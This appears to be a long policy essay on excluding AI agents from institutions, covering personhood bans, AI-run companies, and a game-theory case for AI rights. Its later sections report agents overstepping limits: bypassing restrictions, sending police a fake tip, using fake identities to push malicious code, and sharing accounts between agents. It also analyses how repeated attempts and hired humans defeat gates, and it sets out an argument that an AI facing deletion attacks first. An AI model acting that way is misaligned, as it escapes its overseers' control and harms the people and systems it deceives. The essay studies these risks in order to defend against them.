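A gatekeeper may earn money from the machines it bars. If a poker site collects $20 a week in fees from a bot, it loses $400 by closing the account on the first day instead of after 20 weeks. Some operators of poker games even buy bots to fill their tables. Survey panels have a similar incentive, because they can sell an agent's answers as long as the buyer doesn't notice. Neither Westwood nor Zhang and colleagues report a panel that tolerates agents for this reason, but Westwood wants panels to disclose how they check their members and would treat any that refuse as high-risk. Published failure rates like those in the table also put pressure on panels, since a researcher using a panel with a 41% failure rate will probably switch to one with a 6% rate.

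Bans also weaken when people and machines share the work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have been moving their own text, but in a 2024 survey that Westwood cites, 34.3% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI for such questions. These are real people with valid accounts. New Instruments' *Who Answered This Survey?* points out that a data checker might flag a real person who handed one survey to an agent but miss hundreds of fake accounts run by someone else.

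Once a third of participants use AI for part of a task, a gatekeeper who strictly enforces a ban loses a third of them. A gatekeeper who allows exceptions has to define where help ends and replacement begins. Wikipedia's exception for polishing one's own prose is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the finished paragraph can't tell whether the editor or an AI wrote the first draft. Options exchanges had the same difficulty with a trader whose only contribution was pressing one key.

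Competition weakens a ban when rivals admit machines and win business by doing so, as happened among the options exchanges. It can also weaken a ban through price. Zhang and colleagues expect that verifying people and detecting agents may make online data more expensive. If a verified response costs $3 and an unverified one $1, a buyer who can't tell them apart will take the cheaper one, and the panel that verifies people will lose the sale. A ban is easier to keep when competitors have one too. Brand said that very few high-stakes exams still allowed remote sittings, so ACCA risked losing few students to more convenient rivals, though the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales still offered some exams online.

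False positives turn honest users against enforcement. When cheats are rare, even an accurate test flags many innocent people, who then face the same severe penalty meant to deter cheats. People will tolerate a lot if they think cheating is common. One accountancy student told PQ Magazine, "Looks like a minority cheating have ruined it for the rest of us", and blamed the cheats, not ACCA, for the long journeys. People who lose an account despite doing nothing wrong are less forgiving. Westwood warns that harder tests may screen out people with less education and people answering in a second language, which would also bias the survey.

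Repeated testing makes the problem worse. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 2.4% of people failed at least one of the five tests in a single survey. If a panel ran those tests in every survey and closed an account at the first failure, about 70% of honest members would lose their accounts within 50 surveys, assuming errors were independent from one survey to the next. If the panel waited for three failures, about 12% would, and an agent that failed every time would collect at most three payments. In practice, some people would probably fail more often than others. Someone who dictates answers instead of typing them might fail survey after survey and lose the account almost as quickly as an agent would.

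## Should the law bar AI from owning property and making contracts?

Almost everywhere, the law already bars AI systems from owning property, making contracts, suing or holding office in their own name, because they are not legal persons. Several US states have written this into statute, while Delaware is considering a kind of company that an AI agent would run. The dispute is over whether denying AI systems rights makes people safer or gives a capable AI less reason to avoid conflict with people.

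A court can enforce legal incapacity by refusing to hear an AI's claim, whereas a survey panel has to find the agents that break its rules. Refusing claims works well against an AI that acts openly in its own name, but much less well against one that acts through a person or a company.

### What an agent can do without rights

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Corporations are legal persons, which is why they can own land and sign leases. AI systems are not, so the law treats what they do as the act of a legal person.

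Whatever an agent buys therefore belongs to its principal, as with the United ticket. The principal also has to pay for it, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view when it called Perplexity's assistant a tool, not a person. Companies can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming their software either. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

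Denying AI agents legal capacity limits what they can enforce more than what they can do. An agent that holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the coins whether or not it legally owns them. But if a supplier takes the coins and delivers nothing, the agent cannot sue. It also cannot register land or open an ordinary bank account in its own name.

### State laws against AI personhood

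Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and four states have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho's law was the first and predates ChatGPT. Public discussion of it was mostly about rights for animals and the environment, while newer bills focus on AI.

| State | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
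| Idaho | Enacted 2022 | No personhood for AI, animals, objects or features of the environment |
| North Dakota | Enacted 2023 | AI left out of the definition of "person" |
| Utah | Enacted 2024 | Government bodies may not grant or recognise AI personhood |
| Tennessee | Enacted 2026 | AI excluded from "human being", "life" and "natural person" |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House, March 2026 | No personhood for AI |
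| Ohio | In a House committee | No personhood, property or corporate office for AI |
| Kentucky | Proposed September 2026 | No personhood for AI, and no using it as a shield from criminal liability |

The votes have been lopsided. Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26–6 and the House 93–2 (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026), and Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94–2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). The Kentucky proposal comes from Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

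These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers expects the laws mainly to keep judges from recognising AI personhood in a future case. The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues. A later legislature could reopen it, but would need the votes to repeal the law.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes furthest, saying that AI systems are not "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property". It would also void any appointment of an AI as a company's officer, director or manager. The owner or user who directed the system would be responsible for harm it caused, and calling a system "aligned" would not excuse anyone. The bill was still in committee in the summer of 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal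 personhood*.

The bill is less clear about who gets the money. Whatever an AI system earns or manages would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Suppose one company builds an agent, a second runs it, and a customer uses it to earn $10,000. All three might fit that description, and the bill does not rank them. Their contracts would probably determine who gets the $10,000, as they do now.

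### Inventors and authors

Courts have tested the default most directly in patent and copyright law, mainly because of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri. He applied for patents in many countries on a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. A US federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023. An Australian judge had accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision. South Africa granted a patent, though its patent office does not examine applications in depth.

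Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture that another of his systems had made. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that US law requires a human author. It reasoned in part that the copyright statute assumes an author who can own property, has a lifespan and can sign documents. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

Thaler argued in Britain that he should at least get the patents because he owned the machine, much as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The court rejected this too, so nobody can patent an invention that has no human inventor, which gives applicants a strong reason to name one. Thaler lost because he insisted that no person had made the inventions. A company that named the engineer who supervised the software would probably have got its patent, since patent offices seldom have grounds to question who the inventor was.

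### A company with nobody in it

*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), by Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposes a way for software to use a company's legal capacity. A founder forms a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. The founder puts in $50,000, say, and signs an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a program decides. Then the founder resigns, leaving the company with no members. The company still owns the $50,000 and can make contracts and sue. The program decides how the company uses these rights, even though it has none itself.

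Many state laws, however, dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set time, often 90 days. Bayern replied that the model statute many states follow lets an operating agreement override most of its rules, apparently including the one on dissolution. He also suggested that two companies could own each other. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, answered in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that legislators never intended such arrangements and that courts would not read the statutes so literally. Scherer is probably right about a company set up as a stunt, but a judge might hesitate to dissolve one with employees and creditors.

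No court is known to have ruled on such a company, and actual attempts have been more limited. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm announced that it had put a program called VITAL on its board, but the program was never legally a director. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law for companies that leave some of their management to code on a blockchain, though these companies still have members.

Delaware's plan, set out in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), goes further and would create a legal form called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Nay runs Norm Ai and argued in *Science* in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from running a company without people. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, an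 AIC could, at its agent's direction, hold and sell property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name.

Delaware would first run a supervised trial, temporarily relaxing some of its rules (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). Legislators will probably not take up the bill until 2027. On 26 October, James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor to ask for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) describes transparency as a large unsettled question.

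One permissive state could weaken the bans in all the others. AI Frontiers notes that the existing bans don't address companies run by AI. US courts generally decide who may run a company under the law of the state that chartered it, so even Ohio's ban on AI managers would be hard to enforce against a Delaware company. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that states compete for company registrations and the fees they bring, so each has a reason to be lenient. Similar competition helped end the options exchanges' bans on computer-generated orders.

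### Human directors and hidden owners

Rules about who may run a company restrict AI, although legislators wrote most of them for other reasons. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be human, and a British company needs at least one human director. An LLC usually needs no board, which is partly why Bayern chose it.

Some countries also make companies disclose their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. Britain publishes this information and, since November 2025, has required directors and owners to verify their identities. The United States passed a disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country. American banks still generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it, so an AI-run company may face stricter checks from its bank than from the government.

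All these rules can be satisfied by a nominee, a person who lends their name as director or owner and follows somebody else's instructions. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted to stay anonymous and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. The experiment concerned human customers, and some countries have tightened their rules since, but an AI agent could have emailed the same requests.

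Nominees take a risk, because directors can be personally liable for what a company does. That deters people with savings and a reputation more than people with neither. The AI also takes a risk, because it cannot sue to get the money back if a nominee who legally owns the company empties its bank account. Legal incapacity therefore makes human intermediaries less dependable for an AI than for a human client, even when the AI can find one.

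### Would an AI with rights have more to lose?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that barring AI from owning property and making contracts makes people less safe. They consider future AI systems with roughly human abilities and goals their makers did not intend. Such a system might escape human control, but it could also lose a fight with people. Its owner may legally delete or retrain it, and has good reason to, because it uses valuable computing power for the wrong goals. The AI then has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack before it does.

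Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They invented the payoffs, but the dilemma depends only on how the payoffs rank.

| What happens | Payoffs if the AI has no rights | Payoffs if it can own property and make contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
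| Only the AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| Only humans attack | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, through repeated trade |

Without rights, an AI that expects peace gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If it expects an attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better either way for both the AI and humans, so both attack and get 1,000. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

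A right not to be deleted could bring peace, but a fragile one. In one version of the model, humans with such a law still exploit the AI but treat it better, which leaves the AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI then prefers obedience to war. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to satisfy the AI, and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI would also doubt the promise, since humans would profit from breaking it.

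Trade makes both sides richer. The AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the deal. No court could enforce a contract not to go to war, because the winner would control the courts. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned 5,001, more than either could gain by attacking. The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could take what it earned, and it needs the right to sue anyone who damages it or its property.

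Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that war remains possible even then, because attacking is still each side's best option if it expects the other to attack. They think granting AIs rights would also reduce this risk, by signalling that people intend to trade.

The result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. Peace would be the better choice again if each trade were worth more than 5. The argument therefore holds only if trade is valuable compared with what an attacker could seize, and nobody knows whether it would be.

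### Wealth, power and incentives

An AI with property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. The model largely leaves out this risk, because an attack has the same payoff of 5,000 whether it comes on the first day or after years of profitable trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the objection but reply that an AI would have to become extremely powerful before it would lose almost nothing in a war and gain nothing from trade. They add that conflict is nearly certain without rights, so in the worst case rights only delay it.

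But delaying a war can harm people if they could have won it early and would lose it later, as Salib and Goldstein also recognise. To reduce this danger, they would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would also give AIs no right to reproduce or to keep their activities private. Enforcing the first ban would require detecting secret self-improvement, which is far harder than refusing to hear a lawsuit.

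The argument also requires people to have something to sell. Suppose an AI can repair a server in one hour but could earn $1,000 in that hour doing other work. If a person takes five hours and charges $200, the AI saves $800 by hiring the person, even though it is better at the job. The saving disappears if the AI can cheaply run another copy of itself to do the repair. Salib and Goldstein accept that their case fails once human work is worth nothing to AIs, or once the energy that keeps people alive is worth more to AIs than the work.

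Finally, the model treats AIs as a single rational player that wants what money can buy. The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. In one experiment that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. An AI might respond to incentives more consistently than people do, or hardly at all. AI Frontiers, which opposes the bans, says researchers still need to find out when legal incentives would influence an AI's behaviour.

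Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject the whole approach. They argue that granting AI almost any right would lead, step by step, to people losing power, and they regard companies run only by machines as a likely first step. They would require every AI system to be registered, to be under human control, and to make decisions in a form that a court can read. Their prediction is as hard to test as the payoffs in the game. The Delaware plan gives it some support, because the plan would let an agent do most of what a company can do without anyone having to call the agent a person.

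### Who pays for the harm?

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Some American lawmakers share this concern and fear that a company could blame its AI and avoid paying, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

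This could happen through limited liability. Suppose a firm with $1 million runs 100 AI agents, and one of them causes a loss of $500,000. The firm can pay in full. If it had put each agent in a separate company with $10,000, the victim could normally collect only $10,000. Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, makes this argument in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so owners could keep dividing their business and escape most of the effect of a minimum-capital rule. Many of the companies would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once, which would defeat any fund that relied on pooling their risks.

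Supporters of the AIC argue in a Fortune commentary (2026) that a company's legal identity gives people a defined party to hold responsible and sue for damages. This helps when nobody can find an agent's owner, but it also lets a rich firm that owns an agent avoid paying damages it would otherwise owe.

Leibo and colleagues would grant AI rights and duties separately rather than all together, so an AI could be open to lawsuits without being able to vote, for example. Their model is maritime law. When a ship's owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the damage it did. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. Similarly, if an orphan agent outlived its owner and earned enough to pay for its own servers, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

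Software is harder to seize than a ship, because a copy may be running somewhere else. The agent's money is a better target, so a state might require a bond like the one in Werbach's registration scheme. Legislators can also bar AI from particular roles without denying it every legal right. Since April 2026, Delaware has barred nonhuman entities from holding licences as doctors or nurses, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The state may soon let them run companies.

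A narrow status of this kind could compensate victims without giving an AI much power, but it would do little for the peace that Salib and Goldstein hope for. An AI that may hold money only to pay for the damage it causes cannot spend its earnings on its own goals, so it gains nothing from trade. To have something to lose, it would need property it could use as it liked, which is the right that worries their critics most.

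## Would exclusion constrain a highly capable AI agent?

The effect of exclusion on a highly capable agent depends largely on who is helping it. An agent needs accounts to use most services, money to pay for them, computing power to run on, and legal capacity to enforce what others owe it. A willing principal, meaning the person or organization the agent acts for, can supply all four. An agent that has no principal, or goes against its principal's wishes, must get some or all of them by itself, and more people have a reason to stop it.

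### When the principal wants the agent inside

Suppose a trader lets an agent run a brokerage account although the broker forbids it. The trader owns the account and the money, pays for the computing power, and legally owns whatever the agent buys. Every check is on the trader, who passes, so none of them stops the agent. The agent doesn't need to be highly capable to gain access, but a more capable one earns more, which gives the trader a stronger reason to break the rule.

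Only the broker has a reason to enforce the ban, because the company that makes the agent wants to keep its customer. The ban deters only people with enough to lose, and a criminal group or a foreign government may have nothing the broker could take.

Limits on the account still work. If the broker lends each customer at most $50,000, an agent can borrow no more than that through one account, however capable it is.

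### When the agent exceeds its instructions

If an agent does something its principal never wanted, the principal, the developer and the gatekeeper all have reasons to stop it, but they first have to find out. The agent also keeps whatever access its principal gave it, so gatekeeping matters only for access it doesn't already have.

Most of the public evidence on highly capable agents comes from tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, or bypassed limits on their own browsing tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. But according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions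 on US government websites* (2026), the White House referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

While making up and performing tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an online form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but did not mention forms. Restrictions on accounts and payments did not stop it, because the public could send tips without an account or a payment. The police system flagged the tip as spam, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. A tip line could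 demand proof of identity, but it would then lose witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 it set agents a hacking exercise with access to the open internet and without the developers' usual filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities online and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The account requirement evidently didn't stop the agent, but the attempt failed because the maintainer refused the code.

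Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports, while the other six models did so in 1 of 79. These rates can't be applied to ordinary use because AISI had removed safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But the agent sometimes went out of bounds even when it had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompts explain only part of the behaviour.

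Payment was an obstacle in the earlier incident in which Mythos 5 struggled with a CAPTCHA at the Python package index. Android Authority reports that the model tried to get money to pay for a phone number. Its malicious package was still online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems.

### When the agent has no principal

An agent might have no principal because its owner has died or it has copied itself out of its developer's reach. It then has to pay for its own computing power. If that costs $50 a day, the agent must find $1,500 a month, keep the money somewhere and pay a company that rents out computers. It cannot legally own the money or sue anyone who takes it. A trader's agent can rely on an account the trader opened years ago, but an agent without a principal may have to find new money and a new supplier whenever somebody cuts it off.

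This agent faces the most checks, but not all the businesses that run them have a strong reason to look for it. Banks have a legal duty to identify their customers, while a company that rents out computers has little commercial reason to investigate a customer who pays on time. The agent also has no principal who would notice unexplained charges and complain. It could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, though it would still need a supplier that accepted that form of payment.

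AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that two models had succeeded at more than 60% of simplified tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves, but that models were unlikely to manage this in real conditions.

### Agents that hire people

A human intermediary could solve many of these problems for an agent. Since February 2026, agents have been able to hire people through RentAHuman, an online marketplace. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, people list their skills and location, agents find them through a software interface, and workers are paid in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. An agent therefore doesn't need a bank account to hire someone. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events as typical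 jobs.

It is hard to tell how much the site is used. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reports that the site claimed more than 70,000 workers when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. According to the founder's page at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the site had 500,000 users and monthly revenue of $20,000 after two weeks, or four cents per user. A reporter for Ars Technica looked for work there and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

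The agents seem to have offered very little work, but people were eager to do it. Landes reports that 30 people applied for one $40 errand, although nobody had completed it. If more agents had money to spend, they could probably hire human intermediaries cheaply. This would undermine even rules that require someone to appear in person, since that person may be working for an agent.

Hired people can also refuse, keep the money or report the job. They are less likely to refuse if they don't know what the job is for, and an agent could divide it so that no single worker sees its purpose. A marketplace could require every agent's operator to prove who they are before the agent can post a job. But a marketplace that earns money from agents' jobs has the same conflict of interest as a poker site that earns rake from bots.

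### Trying again and again

A gate that stops 95% of attempts can still fail against an agent that keeps trying. If an agent makes 60 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The table shows how this chance grows with the number of attempts.

| Share of attempts stopped | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 60 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
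|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 63% |

To keep the chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds down to 5%, the gate would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts, and it would probably turn away many people as well. Limiting the number of attempts is usually easier. If each attempt uses up a scarce identity, as a one-per-person credential might require, an agent with one identity has a 5% chance of getting through, and an agent with three has a 14% chance.

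The identities have to be scarce in practice, though. An agent that can buy them needs 20 on average to get in once, which would cost $600 at the $30 that buyers reportedly paid for iris data. That price might deter forum spam, but not theft from a bank account containing $1 million.

A gate can also make persistence dangerous for the agent. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of alerting someone who shuts the agent down for good. The agent then gets in before being shut down only one-third of the time (5 ÷ 15), however long it keeps trying. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor of this kind on the developer's side. When it flags an attempt to escape a test, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A website can usually only block the action, unless it knows whom to contact about the agent.

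All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. If an agent fails because it lacks some ability the gate always requires, its sixtieth attempt is no more likely to succeed than its first, and copies of the same model will tend to fail together. But if the agent learns from its failures, its chances improve with each attempt, and what one copy learns may help the others.

In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Those agents did not have to get past the account gate, so the 122 runs were not independent tests of the gate.

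Gates can also fail together. An agent that must pass three independent gates in one attempt, with a 5% chance at each, succeeds on average once in 8,000 attempts. But suppose the gates belong to a bank, a phone company and a computing company, and the phone and computing companies accept anyone with a valid bank card. An agent that gets past the bank then gets past all three, so its chance is one in 20.

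Even independent gates are much weaker if the agent can attack them one at a time. It needs 20 attempts on average to pass each gate, so passing all three takes an average of 60 attempts if it keeps the access it has already won, compared with 8,000 if every failure sends it back to the start. Gatekeepers can recover some of this protection by making access expire, so that an agent loses the access it won at the first gate while it is still working on the third.

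### What a leaky gate is still good for

A gate that an agent eventually passes can still slow it down, cost it money and leave a record. In the AISI incident, GitHub's restrictions did not stop the agent, but it used an anonymity network to get round some of them, and this traffic set off the security alert. The delay that a gate causes is much more useful if somebody is monitoring the activity. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

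Gates can also leave a decision with a person, as the maintainer's refusal shows. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Such an agent might write code that a reviewer could find nothing wrong with. Human review will therefore probably protect less as agents improve, unless reviewers also get better tools.

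Excluding agents may even encourage worse behaviour. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. If a user tells an agent to book a flight and the airline bans agents, the agent can complete its task only by breaking the ban. Salib and Goldstein make a related argument about AI systems that have no lawful way to pursue their goals. An airline could reduce the incentive to break the ban by letting the agent prepare the booking and hand it to the traveller for payment.

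### If institutions open the gates themselves

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a danger that does not require any agent to break a rule. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work. About 60% of US GDP, for example, pays for labour. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep strict human oversight will lose business to those that do not. In this scenario, governments will face similar pressure, and the institutions that could exclude AI will want to admit it.

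The obvious way to reduce the competitive pressure to replace people is to reserve some roles for them by law. If every bank in a country must have a person approve each loan, no bank there can gain an advantage over the others by doing without one, though foreign banks may still be cheaper.

A law that requires human approval can easily keep a person in the job while leaving the decisions to an AI system. Suppose the system assesses 2,000 loan applications a day and one officer must approve its recommendations. In an eight-hour day, the officer has about 14 seconds for each. The officer will approve almost all of them, much as options traders pressed a key to send orders that their computers had chosen.

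To keep the decision human, the law would also have to require that officers get enough time for each application. At half an hour per application, the bank would need 125 officers. If each costs $40 an hour, the review adds $20 to every application, which is 0.2% of a $10,000 loan but 20% of a $100 loan. Reserved roles are therefore more likely to last where decisions are few and the stakes are high, such as sentencing a defendant or going to war. They will be hard to defend in routine work, where the reviewer's time costs a large share of what the decision is worth. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee closely, so giving officers more time may not be enough.

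People in reserved roles would also lack the protection that human workers have had until now, which is that employers need them. A bank that needs loan officers has to treat them well enough to keep them, but a bank that employs them only because the law requires it will want the law changed. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They add that a state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' work has little incentive to represent those citizens. The laws that reserve roles for people would then depend on a political system that was becoming less responsive to people.

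This is a good reason to start by excluding AI agents from the roles that control the rules, such as voting, legislating and judging. There are relatively few legislators and judges, so society would lose little by keeping them human, and these people could restore other protections later. But they would have to make the decisions themselves, because a legislator who passes whatever an AI system drafts is in the same position as the loan officer with 14 seconds.

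Reserved roles could do more about another problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which a profession loses skills before AI has replaced it. If people expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to train them. A legal guarantee that some jobs will remain gives people a reason to learn them. Without people who have those skills, nobody would be competent to check the AI's work.

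*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. If progress stalled, roles reserved for humans would face weaker competition. There is little sign of a stall in at least one field, hacking. AISI has reported that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has become faster.

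### Gates, models and computing power

Controls on the model can act before an agent reaches an institution's own checks. If training makes a model unwilling to deceive a maintainer, or a monitor blocks the attempt, the maintainer doesn't have to notice anything. These controls need to be the first defense against agents that exceed their instructions, because an outside institution may see only a small part of what an agent is doing. They help much less when a principal sends an agent where it is unwelcome. A model has no obvious reason to refuse to book a flight, so an airline that objects to agents booking flights must rely on its own checks.

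An agent without a principal first needs computing power, since it can do nothing without somewhere to run. Control is easiest while the most capable models need large data centres, which have few owners. But AISI's trends report notes that the cost of developing a system with any given level of ability has fallen quickly. A limit that confines an ability to a few companies this year may not do so in three years.

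Controls on models can also fail completely. AISI found ways to defeat the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this took experts more than seven hours on one system and only ten minutes on another released six months earlier. Users of open-weight models can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitors, and the developer cannot repair downloaded copies. According to techUK, the best open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones in December 2025. If that gap persists, once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, institutions will have less than a year to prepare for open models that share it.

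Institutional checks can still work after such a failure, because a bank's identity check doesn't depend on which model an agent uses or whether its developer was careful. But these checks work only if the agent has to request access. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got in without requesting it, so an institution needs secure computers before its exclusion rule can have much effect.

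If controls on computing power fail, a bank can still refuse to open an account for an AI agent. Controls on computing power are a weaker backup if a bank's checks fail, because an agent with an account can rent computing power like any other customer. The companies that rent out computers could rely less on banks by checking their larger customers' identities themselves, instead of treating a working bank card as proof.
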